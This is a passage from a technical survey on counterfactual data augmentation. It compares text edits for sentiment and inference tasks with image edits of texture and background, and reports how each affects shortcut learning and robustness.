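CAD raised the number of false alarms in both cases. Part of the increase may have come from the models flagging more posts of every kind, since they also missed far fewer harmful ones. The overall score, which takes both kinds of error into account, improved. But false alarms still matter here, because the wrongly flagged posts can come from people describing abuse they have received.

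Results on a separate set of test cases for hate speech detectors link the errors more closely to the choice of edits. On these cases, CAD reduced false alarms from 24% to 8%. Most of the hate speech edits had changed emotional words, and the posts that only the model trained on originals got wrong included expressions of affection for a minority. A model trained only on edits to group words had the highest false alarm rate. An equal mixture of edits reduced that rate without lowering the overall score.

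Adding more varied edits does not always help. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) combined human edits with edits from three language models. On data from outside the training source, the combination gave the best results for sexism, but human edits alone were better for hate speech. Many of the machine edits had failed to change the label, so they added mislabeled examples along with the variety.

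### Can training recover the unedited features?

Fan and colleagues try to solve the problem without collecting new edits by blending a model trained on originals with one trained on CAD. The first still uses the core features that editors ignored, and the second avoids nuisance features, so the blend can do better than either. In the linear example with *a* = 0.25, the best blend has an accuracy of 77.5%, compared with 76.0% for the model trained on originals and 69.1% for the one trained on CAD.

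For real text, Fan and colleagues treat originals and edits as two data sources and add a penalty that favors features with the same relation to the label in both. A second penalty keeps the internal representations of an original and its edit similar in the respects that don't affect the prediction. For RoBERTa trained on human edits, the method added 1.4 points on reviews from other sources and 1.7 points on MNLI. Its 72.7% on MNLI is slightly lower than the 73.8% Joshi and He obtained from ordinary data, although the experiments are not directly comparable.

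*PairCFR* points out that an unchanged feature pushes the model's output in the same direction for both members of a pair, so it can't help to separate them. The usual loss therefore concentrates on the edited words. The method's contrastive loss also compares each text with unrelated texts that have the opposite label. These differ in many features besides the edited ones, which encourages the model to use more of the context. The method did better than the alternatives on three of four outside datasets for each task, though some of the gains were slight.

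The linear model suggests a limit to such methods. An unedited core feature and a nuisance feature both point to the right label in the originals and to the wrong one in the edits. If they are equally strong, no training method can tell them apart from the pairs alone. Distinguishing them requires more information, which could come from editing the neglected feature.

Some recent methods that use language models to edit examples deliberately limit what the model changes. *SALAD* (2025) directs the model towards words from selected parts of speech, chosen by how much they affect accuracy, and for natural language inference it only swaps entailment and contradiction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) has the model edit only the premise, which helps against shortcuts based on the hypothesis alone. But these restrictions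 also determine which core features the training pairs can reveal, so even precise edits may miss some of them.

*Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) uses varied edits from the start, but ones that preserve the label. For MNLI it uses seven kinds of edit, including changes to negation, word overlap, sentence length and grammatical voice, and discards any variant whose label no longer fits. Human editors had strengthened two of these cues, negation and overlap. Edits like these can counter both directly, but only because the researchers already knew to target those cues.

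## Counterfactual text produced by programs and language models

Kaushik and colleagues paid about 94 cents for each usable revision, and human editors tend to repeat the same few kinds of change. A program can edit thousands of texts for far less money. But it needs a way to choose which words to change, and someone has to check that the correct label changed.

### Swapping words by rule

The simplest programs swap words using a fixed list of pairs, such as "he" and "she". Adding a swapped copy of every text to the data stops gender from predicting the label, as long as the correct label doesn't depend on gender. Lu and colleagues (2018) used this method against gender bias, and Zmigrod and colleagues (2019) extended it to languages with grammatical gender, where changing one word requires changing others. In Spanish, a tired doctor is "el médico cansado" if he is a man and "la médica cansada"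 if she is a woman, so all three words change.

In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) replaced words with antonyms to generate examples with the opposite label. One book review in their dataset reads "This was a free book that sounded boring to me." Many negative reviews in the dataset contain "free", so a classifier learns to treat the word as negative. Replacing "boring" with "interesting" and relabeling the sentence as positive creates a pair in which "free" appears once with each label.

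To identify "boring" as the word to replace, the program first trains a simple classifier and lists the words with large weights, which can also include "free". For each word, it then searches for a sentence that has the opposite label and differs in little more than that word. "This was an amazing book" matches "This was a boring book", which suggests that "amazing" and "boring" determine the label. On film reviews, the method selected 32 words, and human annotators agreed with 27 of them.

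The table shows a linear classifier's accuracy on long film reviews. The workers in Kaushik and colleagues' study wrote the revised test reviews.

| Added to the 1,707 original reviews | Original test reviews | Revised test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 61.5% |
| Antonym swaps, words chosen by the program | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Antonym swaps, 282 words chosen by people | 77.3% | 85.7% |
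| Human revisions | 81.8% | 86.9% |

Training on antonym swaps from a human word list gives nearly the same accuracy on revised reviews as training on human revisions. Wang and Culotta found that about 100 words gave most of the gain. They attribute the lower accuracy on original reviews to the loss of shortcuts that still work there. But human revisions also weaken those shortcuts and did not lower accuracy in this way, so faulty swaps are probably part of the reason. In an example from *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022), a "good enough film that unfortunately leaves you a little sad" became one that "luckily" does so. The new sentence is still positive, but the program labels it negative.

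### Generators with more freedom

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on pairs of related sentences to write many kinds of variation. Users leave blanks where the text should change and pick a control code for the type of change. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight codes, including negation, quantifier changes, word swaps, insertions and deletions.

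A control code specifies a type of edit, but not the label that should result. *AutoCAD* (2022) points out that people therefore still have to label Polyjuice's output. Wu and colleagues report that labeling it takes about 70% less annotation effort than writing the examples by hand.

*CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) gives a language model words from real text. Its search model, trained on human-edited pairs, finds sentences that resemble the original but have the opposite label. For film reviews, it searches about 8 million sentences. The program extracts the main words from the sentences it finds and passes them to GPT-3, along with instructions that Kaushik and colleagues had written for their workers. When a negative review called a film "low class torture", GPT-3 alone changed this to "high class torture". Given retrieved words that included "spectacular" and "production",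 it wrote "high class production".

In an experiment with 200 sentence pairs, human editors who saw the retrieved sentences wrote more varied edits than those who didn't, but their edits also changed more of the text.

Howard and colleagues abandon minimal edits and generate new sentences with two versions of GPT-2, one fine-tuned on positive reviews and the other on negative ones. To reverse the sentiment of a negative sentence, they use the positive model to generate a new one that should contain the original's main concepts, which are mostly nouns. For example, "The motorcycle is the worst part in the game" became "The best part of the game is the motorcycle chase sequence." Without the requirement to keep these concepts, training on the new sentences helped less on every test set except ordinary film reviews.

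### One sentence pair from span to training set

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, generate more candidates than they need and use a second model to reject the bad ones. Their method edits only the premise. Suppose the premise is "Students are inside of a lecture hall", the hypothesis is "Students are indoors", and the label should change from entailment to contradiction. The steps are:

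1. A parser splits the premise into spans, such as "Students" and "inside of a lecture hall". Nobody can tell in advance which span will flip the label, so the program tries each one.
2. The program replaces the span with a blank and asks GPT-3 to fill it so that the hypothesis becomes false.
3. Simple rules discard candidates that copy the prompt, share too many words with the hypothesis or flip the label with a common negation word.
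4. A teacher model, already trained on natural language inference, estimates how far the edit has moved the pair towards the new label.
5. Pairs with a large enough shift join the training set alongside their originals.

The measure in the fourth step is:

Δ = *p*(*l*′ | *P*′, *H*) − *p*(*l*′ | *P*, *H*)

*P* and *P*′ are the old and new premises, *H* is the hypothesis and *l*′ is the new label. The table applies the steps to four invented candidates with invented probabilities, assuming the teacher gives the original pair a 0.01 probability of contradiction.

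| New premise | Probability of contradiction | Δ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students are on a beach | 0.97 | 0.96 | Kept |
| Students are near a lecture hall | 0.20 | 0.19 | Rejected, since they may be in another building |
| Teachers are inside of a lecture hall | 0.05 | 0.04 | Rejected, since the students could be anywhere |
| Students are not in any building | not computed | not computed | Rejected for its negation word |

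The last candidate is a genuine contradiction, but keeping many like it would strengthen the link between "not" and contradiction.

Because the program masks only one span, the hypothesis and the rest of the premise stay the same word for word. But the mask doesn't limit what GPT-3 writes in the blank, and a phrase as long as "On a crowded beach in the middle of summer" would also pass. If edits towards contradiction were usually longer than edits towards entailment, the length of the premise would predict the label, and rules about overlap and negation would not detect this.

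### Two kinds of faulty edit

An edit can fail to change the correct label, or it can change a nuisance feature along with the label, and these two errors affect training differently.

Suppose 1,000 book reviews contain the word "free", and 800 of them are negative. A program writes one edited copy of each review and gives it the opposite label, but 10% of the edits, spread evenly over both labels, leave the opinion unchanged.

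| Reviews containing "free" | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 800 | 200 |
| Copies, by assigned label | 200 | 800 |
| Copies, by true label | 260 | 740 |
| All 2,000, by assigned label | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All 2,000, by true label | 1,060 | 940 |

The model trains on the assigned labels, and by those labels the reviews with "free" are split evenly between positive and negative, whatever the error rate. The errors instead weaken the core feature, the opinion expressed in a review, which matches the label only 95% of the time because 100 of the 2,000 labels are wrong. If people correct those 100 labels, the core feature recovers, but 53% of the reviews with "free" are then negative. Before augmentation the figure was 80%, which is 30 points above an even split, and a 10% failure rate leaves a tenth of that excess, or 3 points.

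Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. A program that always replaces "unfortunately" with "luckily" and labels the result negative would teach a model that "luckily" is a negative word.

Even a perfect check of the labels can miss the second error. When human editors inserted negation words to create contradictions, the new labels were correct, but the edits strengthened the shortcut of predicting contradiction from negation words.

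GPT-3 also often edits text by negating it. Dixit and colleagues sorted roughly 9,500 of its edits to sentence pairs by type, and 1,400 were negations. When GPT-3 also received retrieved words, the number fell to 691. They then added each set of edits to the training data and tested models on HANS, which checks whether models rely on superficial patterns such as word overlap. Accuracy was 68.2% without edits, 64.4% with GPT-3's unaided edits and 72.6% with the retrieval-based ones. HANS does not specifically test negation, so the drop probably reflects simple, repetitive edits in general.

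### How often the label really changes

Three of these projects had people check a sample of the edits.

| Edits | Share with the intended label |
|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, human edits | 82.6% |
| Sentence pairs, DISCO | 83.1% |
| Sentence pairs, CORE | 60% |
| Film reviews, CORE | 59% |
| Review sentences, NeuroCounterfactuals that keep a neutral opening | 46% |
| Review sentences, NeuroCounterfactuals that start from the first word | 40% |
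| Review sentences, antonym swaps | 28% |

For the first two rows, Chen and colleagues compared 510 DISCO examples with human edits from Kaushik and colleagues' dataset. Three annotators labeled each new pair without seeing the original, and the study took the majority label. DISCO's half-point advantage is too small to mean much in a sample this size. Differences by direction were larger. Human editors were better at turning entailment into contradiction (86.4% against 78.5%), while DISCO was better at the reverse (92.4% against 82.3%).

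The human figure also reflects disagreement about the labels. Three workers had checked every human edit when Kaushik and colleagues built the dataset, yet the new annotators disagreed with about one label in six. Many of those pairs are probably ambiguous, so any generator is unlikely to score close to 100%.

The lower figures come from smaller samples and different standards. Dixit and colleagues checked a sample of 100 by hand. Howard and colleagues checked 50 sentences per method, without knowing which method produced each, and counted many ungrammatical sentences as failures. Only DISCO's rate covers edits that a separate classifier had filtered for the right label. All the generators date from 2022 or earlier, and a current language model would probably make fewer mistakes.

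### Gains on other data

Even edits with many wrong labels can improve accuracy on new sources. Dixit and colleagues added equal numbers of examples from several sources to the full set of film reviews and trained DeBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT. The first three columns are tests from other datasets, and the last is a contrast set of film reviews.

| Added to the film reviews | Tweets | Short film-review excerpts | Yelp | Contrast set |
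|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 81.4% |
| Ordinary Amazon film reviews | 69.7% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 82.2% |
| Human edits | 75.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-3 edits without retrieval | 75.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 83.4% |
| CORE edits | 78.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 84.6% |

CORE did better than human edits on all three outside datasets, even though about 41% of its labels were wrong. But CORE's edits equaled only 7% of the original data, so these errors made up less than 3% of all training labels.

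With so few edits, CORE can't have removed much of any correlation either. Under the linear model described earlier, even correctly labeled edits in this proportion would leave unedited features with about 87% of their original association with the label. Some of the gain may come from the new vocabulary that retrieval adds. The search corpus included Yelp reviews, which makes the Yelp test less independent, but GPT-3 did just as well on that test without retrieval.

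Howard and colleagues found smaller gains with RoBERTa. They added 2,203 sentences from each source to 8,173 originals and averaged the results over 30 training runs. Accuracy on Amazon product reviews was 90.4% without edits, 91.0% with antonym swaps and 91.9% with either human edits or NeuroCounterfactuals that keep a neutral opening. On Twitter, human edits did better (80.3% against 78.7%). Adding more NeuroCounterfactuals raised accuracy on edited film reviews, but accuracy on Amazon reviews leveled off, much as it had with more human CAD.

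Chen and colleagues tested whether DISCO was more useful than additional ordinary data. The tests in the table are a difficult subset of MNLI, the QNLI dataset on whether a sentence answers a question, and a stress test with distracting or noisy text.

| Training data | Examples | Difficult MNLI | QNLI | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of SNLI | 100,000 | 78.0% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| Part of SNLI and human edits | 108,330 | 79.0% | 72.8% | 71.3% |
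| Part of SNLI and DISCO | 165,418 | 80.5% | 77.7% | 77.0% |
| DISCO alone | 75,000 | 79.2% | 79.1% | 76.3% |
| All of SNLI | 549,367 | 78.5% | 64.5% | 72.4% |

In the last row, the important baseline, more than five times as much ordinary data did not produce the same gains. The comparison with human edits is less balanced because DISCO added nearly eight times as many examples.

The filter may also have contributed more than clean labels. The teacher has 1.3 billion parameters and had trained on several inference datasets, including MNLI, the source of one of the tests. Its choice of which pairs to keep can pass on some of what it learned from those datasets to the smaller model. The ordinary SNLI data carry no such information. One could separate the two effects by using a teacher trained only on SNLI, or by having the same teacher select ordinary SNLI pairs.

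### Edits aimed at known phrases

DISCO tries every span in the premise and does not target a particular shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, from December 2025, instead starts with a list of two-word phrases that predict the label in SNLI. It scores each phrase *w* for each label *l*:

score(*w*, *l*) = log(count of *w* with *l*) × log(*P*(*l* | *w*) / *P*(*l*))

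The first factor gives higher scores to common phrases, and its logarithm keeps the most frequent ones from dominating. "Nobody is" appears in 1,784 hypotheses, all labeled contradiction, and scores 8.26. "In the" appears 33,127 times, but only 42% of those cases are labeled contradiction, so it scores about 2.2. A standard measure that uses the raw count ranks "in the" first. The method also finds phrases for the other labels, such as "is outside" for entailment and "tall human" for neutral.

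For pairs containing the top phrases, GPT-5-mini rewrites the premise and keeps the hypothesis. In one example, the hypothesis is "The boys are outside", and the model rewrites the premise so that the boys' trampoline is inside, which changes the label from entailment to contradiction. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judge whether each edit is small, natural and correctly labeled, and the pipeline keeps only edits that both approve. Each phrase now appears equally often in original pairs and in edited pairs with a different label.

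The training set has 14,631 originals with these phrases, their 14,631 edits, and 29,262 ordinary pairs that the program redraws for each pass through the data. The ordinary pairs are meant to keep the model from forgetting what it learned from SNLI. The experiment used ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained model. Consistency again means getting both versions of a pair right.

| Training | Accuracy on SNLI | Consistency on edited pairs |
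|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| SNLI, then originals and edits | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| SNLI, then originals, edits and ordinary pairs | 88.4% | 81.0% |

The ordinary pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing consistency. The phrases were also strong cues, since a model that saw only the hypothesis scored 49.3% on the edited test set. Such a model can score at most 50% there because every hypothesis appears with two different labels.

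The 17.5-point gain in consistency is harder to interpret because the test edits came from the same generator, instructions and judges as the training edits. The model may have partly learned how GPT-5-mini edits, just as models trained on human CAD can learn workers' habits. The paper includes no test on another dataset or on human edits, and no comparison with an equal amount of other counterfactual data. GPT-5-mini was also one of the two judges. The paper mentions manual checks of the test set, but not their results or the share of edits that the judges rejected. The experiment therefore can't show how reliably a recent model writes minimal counterfactuals.

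The design also adds a new cue, because an edited premise never has the neutral label. GPT-5-mini edits premises to swap entailment and contradiction, and to turn neutral pairs into one or the other. A model that learned to recognize GPT-5-mini's style could rule out "neutral" without using the hypothesis. Having GPT-5-mini write some neutral edits would weaken that cue.

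## Randomizing texture and background in images

Edits to training texts usually reverse the label, while edits to training images more often preserve it and randomize a nuisance feature, such as an object's texture or background. A program can make these image edits without interpreting the image's content, but some require a segmentation mask, which marks the object's pixels. The edits can also leave traces that a model might learn from.

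| Edit | Needs a mask? | Possible traces |
|---|---|---|
| Repaint the picture in a random style | No | Sharp brushstrokes, lost color |
| Paste the object onto another background | Yes | Cut edges, a rim of the old background, unnatural size |
| Fill in the object or its surroundings | A mask or a box | Repeated or scrambled patterns, the outline of the hole |
| Randomize a simulated scene | No, the simulator places the object | Unrealistic surfaces and lighting |

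### Repainting pictures in random styles

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, modified the photographs in ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. They used a style-transfer program that kept the large shapes in each photograph but replaced its texture with the style of a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434. In one image from the resulting dataset, Stylized ImageNet, a lemur has the right outline but brushstrokes in place of fur.

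To check that the texture cue was gone, the researchers used a network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its five best guesses included the right class 70.0% of the time when it was trained and tested on ordinary photographs, and 10.0% of the time when it was trained and tested on stylized pictures.

The test for shape preference used 1,280 pictures of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the figure was 22% after ordinary training and 81% after training on Stylized ImageNet. The test pictures were made with a different style-transfer program from the one used for Stylized ImageNet, so the network hadn't simply learned to handle one program's output.

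The cost in accuracy depended on whether ordinary photographs stayed in the training set.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.1% |
| Stylized pictures only | 60.2% |
| Both | 74.6% |
| Both, then ordinary photographs again | 76.7% |

The network that chose shape 81% of the time is the one that lost 16 points, not the one that gained half a point.

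Training only on stylized pictures also made the network more accurate on images with noise, altered contrast and most other distortions, except blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network came to rely on sharp edges. If so, the network learned from an artifact of the editing.

### Does a preference for shape make models robust?

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the network's resistance to distortion to its use of shape. But repainting also makes the training data much more varied, which could have the same effect. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues separated the two explanations in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021). They used edge maps, which are line drawings of the contours in a photograph, to remove texture without adding a new style.

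They trained a smaller network on 20 ImageNet classes. After training on each edited set below, they ran a second stage that mixed in ordinary photographs. The middle columns show answer counts for 100 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and the last column shows average accuracy under 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and frost.

| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
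|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Networks trained on edge maps classified images by shape more often than those trained on stylized photographs, but were slightly less accurate on corrupted images than networks trained the ordinary way. The most robust network classified by shape less often than any other network trained on edited images. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that the preference for shape is a byproduct. The second stage gave edge maps only a hundredth of the weight of photographs, which might have limited their benefit, but stylized edge maps had the same low weight and still raised accuracy by 7 points.

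The ordinary network also seems to have learned about shape but to make little use of it. When the researchers adjusted only the scale and offset of its internal signals to suit stylized pictures, the number of pictures it classified by shape, in a larger set of 400 conflict pictures, rose from 63 to 130. This fits the assumption behind last-layer retraining.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) questions the conflict test. The test's pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. The researchers instead suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. ResNet-50 kept 80% when they smoothed away texture but only 28% when they cut the picture into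 a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces. They conclude that the network relied mainly on local shape. With a modern training recipe, the same network kept 62% after shuffling.

However, the two changes were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The rise from 22% to 81% is still good evidence that stylized training changes which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary networks depend mostly on texture.

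Repainting also assumes that texture and color are nuisance features. Burgert and colleagues found that models for medical images relied more on color than models for everyday photographs did, and that models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. If those cues are core features, repainting would destroy information the model needs.

### Measuring reliance on the background

Stylization changes the texture of both the cow and the grass, but it doesn't separate them. Separating them requires cutting out the animal and pasting it onto another background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Noise or Signal* to test and train models. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. The segmentation program GrabCut found each object within a box that people had drawn around it.

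Their background test compares accuracy on two sets of edited pictures. The first set pastes each object onto a background from another picture of the same class, and the second uses a background from a randomly chosen class. The drop in accuracy from the first set to the second, which they call the BG-gap, measures how much the model relies on the link between background and label. Both sets contain cut edges, so the comparison excludes the effect of pasting. That effect could be large, since a network with ordinary training scored 86.0% on unedited pictures and 73.8% on objects with same-class backgrounds.

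The table shows how the choice of training backgrounds changed the result. All the networks are ResNet-50s trained on equally many pictures.

| Training backgrounds | Unedited pictures | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 |
| Random | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | −0.2 |
| Always from the next class | 52.3% | 48.5% | 53.3% | −4.8 |
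| Black | 54.6% | 47.6% | 35.9% | 11.8 |

Training on random backgrounds eliminated the drop in accuracy and raised accuracy on images with random backgrounds by 18 points. Familiarity with pasted images may explain some of that gain, but it can't explain why the drop disappeared.

Training on randomized backgrounds lowered accuracy on unedited pictures by 12.7 points. One reason is that the background often helps, and the ordinary network needed it to classify about 35% of the test pictures correctly. Another may be poor cutouts, since the researchers removed the worst ones by hand from the test set but not from the training set. Limiting which backgrounds a program pastes in is one way to keep useful context.

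The last two rows show why the new background has to vary independently of the label. When each class always received backgrounds from the next class on the list, the network learned this pattern and scored 78.1% on test pictures that followed it. The network trained on black backgrounds, which carry no information about the class, didn't learn to ignore real ones. It scored 84.2% on objects against black and less than half that on random backgrounds.

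Training on a broader dataset can reduce the drop without any pasting. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had a drop of 6.0 points, compared with 14.3 for one trained on a larger version of the nine-class dataset. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more images explained much of the difference.

### What pasting leaves behind

The edges left by cutting out an object do little harm if every class has them, but leftover background around the object can be harmful. If a cow is cut out with a fringe of grass around its legs, a model could still use the grass to identify it, even if the new backgrounds are random.

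An object's size can also be a clue to its class. Xiao and colleagues tested networks on images in which tiled background covered the object's bounding box. The network trained on objects against black backgrounds still classified about 23% correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, apparently because it used the size of the covered area. The network trained on random backgrounds scored only 15%.

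Recent methods address several of these traces. *ForAug* (2025) first fills the hole that the object left in each background, so that no second animal or empty outline remains. It then varies the object's size and position, smooths the boundary and mixes in some unedited pictures. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses a detector to find the object and a generative model to fill the hole, which avoids hand-drawn masks. It then pastes the object onto an example of a randomly chosen background type. This still requires labels for the background types, and any object the detector misses would stay in the supposedly empty background.

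*On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) takes backgrounds from generated scenes as well as other photographs. It also uses patchworks of several backgrounds, which add variety within a single picture.

### Filling in the object or its surroundings

In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) added two edited versions of each image to the training data. One version keeps the object and its label but replaces the background with noise or shuffled pixels. The other removes the object and fills the hole, and training penalizes the model by −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability it assigns to the original label. If a cow is removed from a pasture, for example, the model has to lower the probability of "cow" to reduce the penalty.

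With only two classes, "not a cow" means "camel", so each background appears once with each label. This balances the backgrounds as a label-flipping edit would, even though the picture contains no camel.

For the ImageNet-9 pictures with the object removed, the researchers cut out a rectangular box instead of following the object's outline, because a bird-shaped hole would still reveal that the picture had contained a bird.

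The table shows results on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Every bird has the expected background in the usual test set and the opposite background in the flipped set.

| Added to the original pictures | Usual backgrounds | Flipped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| Bird replaced by shuffled pixels | 98.1% | 71.7% |
| Bird filled in by a generative model | 95.2% | 85.6% |
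| Background replaced by noise | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| The last two together | 94.8% | 89.6% |

Penalizing the model's sensitivity to pixels outside the bird raised the last figure to 90.6%. The quality of the filling mattered a great deal, because a patch of shuffled pixels is easy to recognize. A model could learn that such a patch means "no bird" and keep using the background in every other picture. The generative model left less obvious traces.

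Results on ImageNet-9 are stronger evidence that models learn from the filling. One method covered the object with repeated tiles of the background. This hardly changed accuracy on unedited pictures (81.9%, against 82.0% without it) but lowered accuracy on pictures with same-class backgrounds from 71.0% to 58.8%. Xiao and colleagues had used tiling to make the backgrounds for those test pictures. The model had probably learned to treat tiling as a sign that the object was missing, and applied this to pictures where the object was present.

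Shuffling the background pixels raised accuracy on unedited ImageNet-9 pictures to 83.5%, but reduced the background drop only from 19.5 to 16.7 points. Adding pictures in which the generative model had filled in the object reduced the drop to 13.3 points. Keeping the original pictures preserved much more ordinary accuracy than training only on random backgrounds, but removed much less of the shortcut.

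The edits improved results only slightly on images from wildlife cameras at new locations. Ordinary training scored 70.2, shuffled backgrounds 70.8, and the best combination of the two edits 72.3, on a scale where guessing gives 50. Scores varied by one to three points between runs. Chang and colleagues had not adapted their generative model to these images.

All these methods assume that the core features lie inside the mask and the nuisance features outside it. A farm's ear tag, for example, is a nuisance feature inside the mask, so it would stay on the cow wherever the program pasted the cow.

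### Randomizing a simulated scene

Simulated images don't need masks because the simulator already has the location of every object. In domain randomization, a program changes the simulated scene before producing each picture. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train a network to locate objects on a table for a robot. The simulator randomized the textures, lights, camera position and up to ten distracting objects. The textures were plain colors, gradients and checks, with no attempt at realism. The researchers hoped that after enough variety, a real table would look to the network like one more variation.

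Changing the texture or background of a simulated scene before rendering keeps shadows and overlaps consistent, which pasting an object onto a new background can't guarantee. This is a true intervention within the simulated world. However, *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) points out that it requires access to the process that generates the images, which isn't available for ordinary photographs.

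On 480 real pictures, the networks located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, and a robot using two of the networks picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts. The errors on simulated training pictures were 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so some difference between simulation and reality remained.

With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell significantly when they contained fewer than 1,000 different textures. Randomizing one factor didn't protect against changes in another. Leaving distracting objects out of the training images raised the average error on real scenes that contained such objects from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

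Background randomization still helps recent robot policies, models that choose a robot's movements. *GreenWAM* (2026) changed one aspect of the scene at a time. New background textures lowered the success rate by 12% and a different table height lowered it by 8%, while lighting and distracting objects changed it by less than 1%. Training with replaced backgrounds raised the success rate by 13.1% in randomized scenes and did not change it in standard scenes.

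If each recorded movement appears with only one background, a policy can still memorize which movement goes with which background. *PRISM* (2026) therefore replays every movement several times in simulation with different lighting and textures. Visual changes do not help the policy handle a different table height, though. Raising the table by 3 cm changes the path the arm must follow, so the policy needs new movements as well as new images.

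## Choosing which features to randomize and which to keep

Randomizing backgrounds lowered accuracy on unedited pictures in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, partly because backgrounds contain useful information. For example, a camera in a Kenyan savanna may photograph an elephant, but one in a Guatemalan forest almost certainly won't. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping the habitat but randomizing details specific to one camera, such as individual trees and rocks.

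### Four parts of an input

Gao and colleagues sort features by whether they depend on the label and whether they depend on the source of the data, such as the camera or hospital. Both criteria apply across all the sources a model might be used on, not just those in the training data.

| Part of the input | Depends on the label? | Depends on the source? | Example from wildlife cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
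| Object | Yes | No | The animal's shape |
| Noise | No | No | The direction the animal faces |
| Useful context | Yes | Yes | Savanna or forest |
| Spurious context | No | Yes | Two trees in view or three |

Generic augmentation randomizes only the noise. A horizontal flip, for example, changes the direction an animal faces, which varies in much the same way at every camera. Domain-invariant augmentation randomizes both kinds of context, so that nothing in the picture identifies the camera. Targeted augmentation randomizes the spurious context and keeps everything else. Ilse and colleagues choose transformations that confuse a domain classifier, which favors domain-invariant augmentation because the habitat helps to identify the camera.

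Useful context can also be part of the object itself. In tissue slides, the appearance of tumor cells depends on the stage of the cancer, and some hospitals treat more late-stage patients than others. The cells' appearance therefore correlates with both the label and the hospital, so a method that removes every difference between hospitals could remove these useful features too.

### Why a few cameras make a rock predictive

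Spurious context is unrelated to the label across all sources, but it can still predict the label in a small sample of them. Suppose developers have two cameras in pasture and two in desert, and the backgrounds differ in 500 small details, such as a rock on the left. Each detail has a 1 in 2 chance of appearing at each camera, regardless of habitat. It has a 1 in 8 chance of appearing at both cameras in one habitat and neither in the other, so on average about 62 of the 500 details will separate the habitats perfectly.

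More pictures from the same four cameras would leave all of these correlations in place, since each camera keeps photographing the same background. More cameras would help, because with ten in each habitat, the chance that at least one detail separates the habitats perfectly is about 1 in 1,000. Gao and colleagues call this the finite-domain effect.

They analyze the effect with a linear model in which every source has fixed attributes, some useful and some spurious. The label is a number:

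*y* = *β*<sub>obj</sub> · *x*<sub>obj</sub> + *β*<sub>use</sub> · *μ*<sub>use</sub> + *ε*

Here *x*<sub>obj</sub> contains the object features, *μ*<sub>use</sub> contains the source's useful attributes, the two *β* terms are weights and *ε* is random error. The learner observes the attributes only through noisy features in each example, so spurious features can also help it predict. For example, if a blurred background might be savanna or forest, a familiar rock can show which it is, but only at a camera from the training data.

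The results use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *D* | Number of training sources |
| *p*<sub>use</sub> | Number of useful context dimensions |
| *p* | Number of context dimensions, useful and spurious together |
| *τ*² | Variance of each attribute between sources |
| *σ*² | Variance of the noise in each context feature within a source |
| *γ*² | The variance ratio, *τ*²/*σ*² |
| ‖*β*<sub>use</sub>‖² | Sum of the squared weights on the useful attributes |

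### Three theorems and a worked case

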